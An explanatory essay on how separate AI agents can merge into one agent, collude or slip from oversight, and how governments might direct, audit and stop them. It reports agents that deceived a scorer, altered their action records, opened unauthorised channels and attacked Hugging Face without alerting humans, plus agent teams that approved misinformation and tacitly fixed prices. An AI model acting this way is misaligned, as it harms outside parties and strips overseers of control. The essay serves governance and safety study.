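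Coders were more deferential than dismissive. In one run, an agent found it could score well by recommending as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and signed off. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer can even make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is someone else's job.

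These are interpretations of transcripts, and the researchers did not isolate each mechanism in a separate experiment. They did test the effect of organisational form by sampling 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles, hierarchies and lines of communication. None of these features changed the scores much, and adding simple forms of review did not close the gap either. The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. When more of the agents had ordinary instructions and fewer had been told to ignore ethics, ethics scores rose and business scores fell.

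Part of the gap may also come from the design of the tasks. In the two software tasks, the business goal conflicts with the ethical one, so a system that is better at attracting views will usually recommend more false stories. A team could score worse on ethics partly because it was better at its assigned job. The ignored emails suggest that task design doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Do better models close the gap?

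Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents:

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

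In the consultancy and in sepsis treatment, the ethics gap and the teams' business advantage both nearly disappeared, so a company would have gained little by using a team. In news recommendation, Opus 4.5 was more cautious than its predecessor both alone and in a team, but the gap between the single agent and the team stayed the same.

Results for other models were mixed. The gaps between teams and single agents were about as large for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4.1. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both teams and single agents scored low on ethics, so Shen and colleagues built a second grader from OpenAI's published rules. Under this grader, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including the one about the bank. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and a single agent did the business task much better.

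All of these models are now out of date. A later experiment, *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), found that teams did worse than single agents on safety goals in most of its tests. The gap showed no clear sign of narrowing as models became more capable, even though the earlier progress from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 might suggest that the problem is going away.

Its explanation recalls the narrow subtasks in Shen and colleagues' transcripts. Agents stay within their assigned roles, which is usually good in an assistant, but then no agent looks after a safety goal that belongs to the whole system. Similarly, an official might notice an obvious mistake in a colleague's file and leave it alone because it is not her case.

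Agents can also mislead one another when they don't divide up the work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments with groups of identical agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers told one randomly chosen agent what all the others thought and asked for its view. Some groups settled on an opinion contrary to the agents' usual leaning, although nobody had told them to agree. The result varied with the model and the subject. When groups running on Google's Gemma model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they always settled on the same one, even if nearly all their members had started out supporting the other.

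*Aligning AI Teams* proposes two remedies: making agents aware of the whole system's safety goals and giving them authority to act on those goals. In the benefit system, the ministry would tell the fraud scorer and the letter program that their joint purpose is to pay people what the law entitles them to, and would let either one hold back a refusal that looked wrong.

Both remedies conflict with Hyland and colleagues' advice to keep each component's information and powers narrow. A letter program that can stop a wrongful refusal needs access to the income records, and it can also delay a correct payment. The ministry would also give all its components a common goal and the means to pursue it, which List requires of a group agent and the original five programs lacked.

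## What could turn separate AI systems into one agent?

A ministry might merge its programs on purpose, but systems can also merge when their designers meant to keep them separate. This happened to about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026.

### An unplanned organisation

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag.

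METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked them for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

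Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to deceive the scorer. They could have passed by submitting their flags, because OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent began assigning work. Some agents tried to make the target programs easier, some tried to alter the records of their actions, and others tried to interfere with the grading. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then replaced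 the file. The first agent later thanked the teammate.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of this project. The agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked. When one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds dropped other work to join, and about 700 eventually took part. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group.

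Some agents gave up their own chance of success. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks. One agent with plenty of budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents also disagreed. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents refused to join the attack and that a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, but it carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute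 deadline. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

METR relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It warns that these readers made mistakes and may have overstated how well the group was coordinated.

### One agent, many agents or a crowd?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as an organisation with a "sprawling hierarchy". OpenAI calls them a "swarm" but says the swarm was not perfectly coherent.

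Unlike people running for the same shelter, these agents took assignments from one another and waited for permission to act, so the group was more than a crowd.

A common aim explains much of what the agents did. Each needed a passing score and believed the same scorer was blocking it, so a trick that worked for one would help them all. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in total, that none of its models had ever solved. A common aim even explains some of the sacrifices, because many volunteers expected the scorer to reject them anyway. It does less to explain why agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

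The group also had much of what List requires of a collective agent. The board gave it a shared picture of the situation, it pursued a goal, and the project outlived the agents that began it. But it had several coordinators with different plans and no reliable way to settle conflicts. The agent that had organised the work on the scorer seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once its own line of enquiry there failed, while hundreds of others continued the attack.

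The intervention test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed could help settle whether the group was one agent. For example, OpenAI could rerun the evaluation and truthfully tell one agent that no scorer would read the records. If the group acted as one agent seeking passing scores, the news would spread, the agents would submit their flags and the attack would end. If many of the agents had come to value access or helping their peers for its own sake, they would carry on. METR could not try this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model. On the evidence so far, the group acted like one agent in its campaign against the scorer but like many agents in most other respects.

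### Five ways for systems to merge

Wentworth and Lorell argued that components might reach a common ranking by bargaining. Systems can also merge without bargaining, in at least five ways.

The first way is through an *orchestrator that gathers information and authority*. Hyland and colleagues warned designers against building one, but the incident suggests that one can also emerge without being designed. OpenAI gave the second agent no authority over the others, but it had its predecessor's notes, a large budget and peers willing to accept work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Each report it received would have helped it choose the next assignment. But it was far from controlling the whole group, since most assignments came from elsewhere and other agents led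 the attack on Hugging Face.

*Joint training on one reward* can merge systems less noticeably. Suppose the ministry trains a fraud scorer and a checker together, and rewards both for every claim they settle within a week. Each objection by the checker delays a claim, so training teaches it to object less. It is still called a checker, but it now serves the same goal as the scorer, much as the actor and critic did in the example of the two application forms.

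OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* offers indirect evidence. OpenAI trains models to share work with other agents through an approved tool. The report says that agents sometimes improvised their own channels during training, even when the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with the approved tool. Comparing the model with a similar one trained without the tool would be a stronger test of this explanation.

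Components that *share a base model* may need little persuasion to act alike. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and METR suggests this may be why they understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to others. Copies can also have the same idea separately. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR thinks the second did not get the idea from the first. But the rest of the agents were copies of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a group like this does not need identical members.

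*Shared memory and open channels* let a project continue after its members stop. Each agent in the evaluation had a limited budget, and its discoveries would normally have been lost when that budget ran out. The board preserved them, and METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Case notes could have a similar effect in a benefit system. If one program wrote "likely fraud" on a file and every later program read it, they would soon all be relying on a judgment about the claimant that none had checked.

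The last route is *selection among rival configurations*. If the ministry tried ten arrangements of its programs every year and kept the one that closed the most claims, an arrangement whose checkers defer would beat one whose checkers argue. After several rounds, the ministry might have a unified system that nobody designed. This route has the weakest evidence. A company that chose on business results alone would have picked Shen and colleagues' less ethical teams over single agents, but that shows selection favouring bad conduct, not unity. OpenAI's training rewarded improvised collaboration, but it selected among a model's actions, not among rival team designs.

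The incident cannot show which route matters most, because the agents had a coordinator, a shared model, training in collaboration and an open channel all at once. Pricing experiments isolate some of these factors.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Firms that agree to keep prices high form a cartel. In *tacit collusion*, firms keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish a price cut.

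Suppose that two shops earn 10 euros a day each when both charge a high price, and 6 when both charge a competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one day, but the rival then keeps its own price low forever. A patient shop values each day's profit at 80% of the previous day's:

- Keep the price high: 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50
- Undercut: 15 + 0.8 × 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 39

An impatient shop that values each day's profit at 40% of the previous day's gets 16.7 from the high price and 19 from undercutting, so it undercuts, and both prices fall even if the other shop is patient.

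In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could, after long training, teach themselves to keep prices above the competitive level and punish price cuts. The punishments faded over several rounds. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much profit each one earns in each situation. Sceptics replied that few firms would pay for such long training, especially as competitors could exploit the result.

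In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on GPT-4, an already trained language model, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not exchange messages. In 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, prices rose above the competitive level. They rose less when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. When the instructions instead repeated that profit came first, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

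Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so avoiding a price war was at least part of the reason. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and made some "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a longer period.

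| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

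Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices also rose more with three agents than with two, so adding a seller did not always help buyers. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that their results held when firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Diversity may therefore protect buyers only in some markets.

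Whether any of this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad one, which covers any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Keppo and colleagues also require the agents to settle on stable prices, but they argue that regulators should look at results because nobody can read a model's intentions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the word to any undesired cooperation between autonomous agents, which would include the attack on Hugging Face. Competition law, however, usually requires an agreement, and two sellers who only watch each other's prices may not have one.

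*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. But it also describes a case that looks much more like an ordinary cartel. In a simulated vending business run by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

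Two sellers that earn a monopolist's profit behave somewhat like one agent that owns both firms. The resemblance is imperfect even in Fish and colleagues' most collusive runs. Prices in those runs sometimes rose above the monopoly level, and a single owner would have cut them to raise total profit.

### A test for more than a collection

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure when a group of models becomes more than a collection of separate agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

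Copies that respond the same way can get stuck in this game. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 304. If every agent picks 30, the total is 300, and if they all move up to 31, it is 310. To reach 304, some agents have to change their number while others keep theirs.

Riedl's test looks for *synergy*, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin, neither result alone tells you whether the coins match, but the two results together do. One of the measures compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do:

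S = I(group now; group next) − the sum of I(each agent now; group next)

Here I is how many bits of information one quantity gives about another, and the group's state is its error, or how far its total is from the target. Suppose the group's current error gives 0.5 bits about its next error, and each of the ten agents gives 0.03. Then S = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which suggests synergy. If each agent gave 0.08 bits, S would be −0.3. The group might still be working together in that case, because the formula counts information that several agents share once for each of them, which lowers S.

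Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. The second added an invented personality, and the third also added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared in all three conditions when Riedl pooled the groups. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual threshold when tested individually, which is no more than chance would produce, so an auditor cannot yet learn much about one particular system from this test.

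The extra instruction had a clearer effect. After Riedl allowed for general trends, three agents' current guesses helped predict the group's next error only in groups that received this instruction. Agents in those groups also settled into more distinct roles, but the groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others.

Riedl's test measures how tightly integrated a group is, not whether it has a goal. Riedl notes that much simpler systems, such as models of how a contagion spreads, can have the same kind of structure. But the experiment shows that a sentence or two in the instructions can make a group more tightly integrated without giving its members a new way to communicate.

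### What keeps systems apart

Coordination is difficult. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, Riedl found that each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%. The agents on OpenAI's message board duplicated work, and one accidentally impersonated another. But within five days they had found ways to reduce these problems, using mailboxes, rules for sharing files and signatures that proved who had sent a message.

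Separate owners help keep AI systems from acting as one agent because they tend to give their systems different aims, data and models. Keppo and colleagues found that several such differences lowered prices. OpenAI's agents had one owner, which gave nearly all of them the same model and kind of task. A ministry that bought all its components from one developer would resemble OpenAI's evaluation more than a market.

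Limits on communication are less dependable. OpenAI meant its agents to have no contact, but they found a way around the barrier. In a market, sellers can signal to each other through prices, which they cannot do business without. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products could also divide the market between them.

Drexler argues that people can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from his 2019 report, he considers what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. He argues that collusion becomes more fragile as the systems grow more numerous and differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles. It is also more fragile if they cannot communicate freely, if each makes a single decision instead of dealing with the others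 repeatedly, and if one can gain by exposing another's deception.

The pricing experiments support parts of this argument, since five sellers barely raised prices and unequal data weakened collusion. They also suggest that the argument is weakest for small groups, such as a debate between two AI systems, which has only two members to corrupt. The attack on Hugging Face does not refute Drexler, because it met almost none of his conditions. Most of the agents were copies of one model, they dealt with one another for days on an open board, and they had nothing to gain by reporting their peers.

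But the incident raises doubts about the last condition. Rewarding a system for exposing others works if the system puts its own reward first. METR looked for agents that used the group's work while contributing only to their own tasks, and did not notice any. Agents that will sacrifice their own chances of success to help their peers may not expose them for a higher score.

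## How can people direct, correct and stop a system with no centre?

If separate AI systems merge into one agent, people may struggle to overrule it. Systems that stay separate pose a different difficulty, because no component contains the goal people want to change and no single switch turns them all off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this account, people must also be able to change their goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough power to deal with obstacles. The subsystems' goals must fit the overall goal and one another. By this standard, a divided system is harder to direct than a single agent, but easier to correct if its parts are loosely coupled. It is also easier to stop in part, though harder to stop completely.

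### Where to put a goal

Suppose the ministry wants fewer wrongful refusals from the five programs in the benefit claim. It could tell a single agent so in one sentence, and the agent would work out the rest. None of the five programs could do anything with that sentence, so officials have to translate it into changes to the system:

| Where the goal goes | Possible change | What could go wrong |
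|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | The income lookup reports the date of each record | The award calculator ignores the date |
| Budgets | Each claim with a large income gap gets 10 euros for checking a payslip | The money runs out in a recession |
| Aggregation rule | A claim goes to a caseworker if both grounds for refusal rest on one record | Claimants wait longer |
| Choice of components | The ministry buys income figures from a payroll service | The service has no data on self-employed people |

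Changing the aggregation rule is usually quickest, because the ministry owns the rule and doesn't have to rebuild any program. But the settings can conflict. If the contract for the income lookup still pays per answer, the supplier has a reason to return the old figure at once, whatever the new task description requires.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to adjust its taxes to reduce inequality. They think this is possible, but that it would shut out competing political values, and that science cannot settle which goal to pursue. One political advantage is that the state would have to spell out its goal precisely, which would let the public argue about it. For example, a ministry might have to write down how many wrongful payments it would accept to avoid one wrongful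 refusal, a number ministries have rarely had to publish.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) applies a similar idea to purchasing. A police department, for instance, would publish its strategy in a standard machine-readable form and test rival AI systems against it before buying one. The department could then not blame an algorithm for a strategy it had chosen itself. It would also have to test the systems together as well as separately, because Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy followed its developer's principles less well than the same model did alone.

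### Rules with penalties

When components belong to different owners, nobody can rewrite every component's tasks, but people can still change the incentives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because it would make the database slower and less accurate for everyone else.

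In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete system of rules. A public rulebook lists what agents may not do. One program, the "Oracle", checks public records for violations, and another, the "Controller", imposes the penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking the rules moves from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and it can work its way back by behaving well. Pierucci and colleagues call this map of states a governance graph. They argue that the graph adds penalties, which written instructions to a model lack.

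A penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose an income service earns 3 euros per lookup if it checks payroll data, and 5 euros if it resells an old figure. Any fine above 2 euros makes checking more profitable if the Oracle catches every violation. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to exceed 8 euros.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that this approach scales well. To check that 100 agents behave well together, an inspector would have to examine each agent and all 4,950 pairs. With a rulebook, the inspector checks the rules once and then keeps track of 100 agents. But their proof covers only the case where one agent breaks the rules and all the others comply. Agents that collude change their behaviour together. Their gains may depend on which agents take part, so a penalty that was large enough last year may be too small after new agents join.

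A companion paper tested the idea on collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two AI-run firms decide repeatedly how much of two goods to produce. The firms could weaken competition by dividing the market so that each made mostly one good. Each condition had 90 runs, using different pairings of three models:

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
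|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% of runs with monitoring and fines. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. A written ban without penalties made no reliable difference.

The Oracle looked mainly for two patterns, firms that specialised and goods that one firm dominated, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same patterns to score collusion. The experiment therefore shows that agents abandon a pattern when it costs them money, but they might still find another way to keep prices high.

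Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, as auditors do. This conflicts with Pierucci and colleagues' public rulebook, which lets owners and regulators predict every penalty. Tax authorities compromise by publishing the tax code but not how they select returns for audit. The same approach would probably work here, as long as anyone who is fined can see the evidence afterwards.

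### Fixing one part without disturbing the rest

In 1962 Herbert Simon explained why some complex systems are much easier to understand and repair than others. He imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently over short periods. The other rooms affect it over longer periods, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is then enough.

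A small model shows what this means for repairs. Suppose the ministry's fraud scorer is too harsh, and a second program, a checker, also scores each claim. The ministry retrains both every week on recent scores, so half of any change in a program's scores carries over to the next week. A fraction *c* of the change in each program also passes to the other. The ministry adds a correction that lowers the fraud scorer's output by 10 points a week:

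- Scorer's total fall next week = 0.5 × scorer's fall + *c* × checker's fall + 10
- Checker's total fall next week = 0.5 × checker's fall + *c* × scorer's fall

If the programs do not affect each other, the scorer settles 20 points lower, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. If they do, the checker settles where half its fall equals *c* times the scorer's fall. The spillover, which is the checker's fall divided by the scorer's, is therefore 2*c*.

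| Cross-effect (*c*) | Scorer falls by | Checker falls by | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 80% |

With weak coupling, the ministry gets almost exactly the repair it wanted, but with strong coupling it gets nearly three times the intended change, and the checker changes almost as much. The delay makes this worse because an official who looked after three weeks at 0.4 would see that the scorer had fallen by 19.1 points and think the repair had worked, even though the scores would go on falling for months.

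A single trained model is often like the strongly coupled case, because the same parameters serve many tasks and retraining it to fix one behaviour can change others. Separate components avoid this only if they are separate in practice. If all five programs run on one base model, updating that model changes them all.

Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Finding the combination by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks when it is set correctly. Likewise, engineers can find faults quickly when they can test each component separately. But every part can pass its own test while the result is wrong, as happened with the benefit claim.

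*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon's account neglects non-linear effects, which can turn a small difference into a large one and make it hard to tell which part caused what. The model above is linear, so a correction twice as large spills over twice as much. Real systems have thresholds, so a two-point change in fraud scores might reverse no refusals, or thousands if many claims sit just above the cut-off.

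### Who notices that something is wrong?

A fault may be easy to repair and still go unnoticed. The US Congress has a similar problem with government agencies because it cannot watch their daily work. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways to supervise them. Legislators can use "police patrols", looking for problems themselves by reading documents, ordering studies and holding hearings. They can also use "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then responding to complaints.

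McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer to rely on alarms because other people do most of the watching and legislators can win credit by fixing problems that voters care about, according to Magazinnik's MIT lecture *The Bureaucracy*. They concluded that Congress was supervising agencies well even when it seemed to be doing little. Magazinnik contrasts this with Rachel Potter's argument that agencies also shape procedures to their own advantage. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, but another paper, on the *efficacy of congressional oversight*, describes the wider debate about legislatures' influence as unresolved after decades of research.

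Complaints work badly as alarms when the people harmed cannot tell what happened. The benefit claimant sees only a refusal letter and not the old tax record behind it, so she may complain about the wrong thing. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to human review burdens people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Officials can also miss the pattern in successful complaints, as they did with Robodebt.

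AI could make routine inspections much cheaper. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an AI auditor could in theory check every decision another system makes, and that the alternative is often no review at all. Suppose a ministry makes 2 million decisions a year, and outdated records cause 400 wrongful refusals. Inspectors who read 1% of the files would find about four of these and might take them for unrelated mistakes. An AI auditor could read every file, but if it caught 90% of the wrongful refusals and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct decisions, it would raise 360 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones. It would help much more if it could also group the alarms by cause and show, for example, that many involved people who had just left a job.

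An auditor also needs independence. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) calls oversight an essential tool for making the separation of powers real, because it lets Congress check the executive. An open agency separates planning from checking in a similar way. But if the ministry that runs the programs also instructs the auditor and can switch it off, the auditor has much less power than a legislature.

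### Can human overseers catch the mistakes?

Many laws rely on a person to check what an algorithm recommends. Green examined 41 such policies. Some only restrict fully automated decisions, and others let officials use their own judgement. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

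Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably. People often defer to the computer. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. People also overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations did not solve these problems, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

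Green concluded that these policies give false reassurance and shift blame from the leaders who choose an algorithm to the staff who use it. He proposed that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval in a public review before using it.

Most of this research dates from before officials worked with chatbots, which may make the problem worse because they can generate arguments for their answers. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, found that training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers more persuasive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could also send human reviewers more requests than the reviewers can read.

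*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control to illustrate what better oversight might involve. Trained controllers continuously watch an AI system's conflict alerts and predicted flight paths, and compare them with flight strips (a separate record of each flight) and alerts from ground staff. The framework does not measure how many errors such controllers catch, but it suggests that Green's overseers often lacked separate information to check a system's output against. A caseworker who sees only the tax record and the fraud score has this problem because the score depends on the record, so a payslip would be more useful than an explanation of the score.

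As in an open agency, overseers of a divided system can read the messages its components send each other, but someone has to decide which of the thousands a person should read.

### A system that nobody assembled

The ministry knows that its five programs form a system, but Tomašev and colleagues are also concerned about systems that form without anyone planning them. Their "patchwork" hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear across a network of less capable agents, rests partly on economics. Using the most powerful model for everything is expensive, so firms will buy cheaper specialist models and software that sends each job to the right one. General intelligence could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. People might also be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

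Single models have improved greatly since Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025, which makes it less likely that a patchwork will reach general intelligence first. But strong models can also join a patchwork, so the need to recognise one remains. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for these signs:

- A network routinely completes tasks that none of its members can do alone, across a very wide range of subjects.
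- The hardest tasks that groups can complete are quickly getting harder, or new combinations of agents keep producing new abilities.
- Some agents form a lasting cluster that exchanges a great deal of information, which they call an "intelligence core".

No sign is conclusive. Any car factory does things that none of its workers could do alone, so the breadth of a network's abilities matters more than whether its agents cooperate. Clusters of agents are also hard to track, because agents can copy themselves or create helpers.

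To keep such networks safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents deal with one another | Identities tied to legal owners, tamper-proof records, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm |
| Agent safety | Set a minimum standard for each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, a restricted workspace |
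| Monitoring | Find new problems quickly | Live tracking, independent human overseers, staged attacks, tools for tracing failures |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons, but several of these measures depend on good records. If agents found an unrecorded way to communicate, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, live tracking, investigators and courts could all miss what the agents said.

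Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because people can regulate dealings between agents in the open instead of trying to align a hidden thought process. This is plausible for markets where owners must register their agents, but much less so for agents that meet elsewhere. Registration also needs a central authority. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture that authority and use it against everyone else. Governing a system with no centre may therefore require creating a central authority and protecting it from capture.

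### Stopping the parts and the whole

Whether many off switches are better than one depends on how the components are connected. Suppose 12 companies each run one component, and each has a 95% chance of shutting it down within an hour of an order. If the components form a chain, a single shutdown halts the output. If they are substitutes, customers will move to any that are still running, so all 12 have to stop. If the companies act independently, the chance that all 12 stop within the hour is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

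Delegation increases the number of agents that people may need to stop. If an agent gives work to three helpers, and each new helper recruits three more, four levels of delegation produce 120 helpers. These helpers may keep working after the first agent stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want networks to track every delegated task so that an authorised person can stop them all. They also want networks to have a safe way to restart after a false alarm.

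They also propose automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions or a group hoarding computing power might trigger one. The mildest response would make transactions slower or more expensive in one part of the market, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Divided systems have an advantage here because people can suspend one fraud scorer and keep paying benefits. If a single agent did both jobs, people might have to stop both, and the agent might resist.

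Deciding which activities are essential is the hard part. The benefit system's income lookup may begin as a minor convenience. If the housing office and the schools later use it to calculate rents and free meals, switching it off will affect people who never applied for the benefit. The staff who run these services may not know how many others depend on the lookup.

Governments can still withdraw automated systems, as Chicago and Amsterdam have shown. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), Chicago announced in February 2024 that it would end its contract for ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. The city planned to keep using it until 22 September, with a short wind-down after that. Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck, a program for selecting welfare applications to investigate, citing test results that showed it did worse than the existing method. *From Democracies to Autocracies*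 (2026) concludes that governments should set clear standards before a trial begins, because these make it easier for officials to abandon a system without losing face. Amsterdam also had a working alternative, and would have found it much harder to act on the test results if it had dismissed its investigators years earlier.

Governments can keep a fallback ready for when a system stops, but it costs money. The ministry might plan to pay everyone the same benefit as last month if any of its programs stops. If 300,000 people receive an average of 600 euros, and 1% of them no longer qualify, the fallback would cost 1.8 million euros a month in wrongful payments. The ministry would also still need caseworkers who could assess new claims by hand.

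## Can a system without goals of its own still slip from human control?

A ministry that needs savings may lay off the caseworkers who could take over from the benefit programs. Switching the programs off then becomes much harder, although no program did anything to protect itself. People can lose control of a system in this way even if neither the system nor any of its parts has a goal that conflicts with theirs.

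### Direction without a goal

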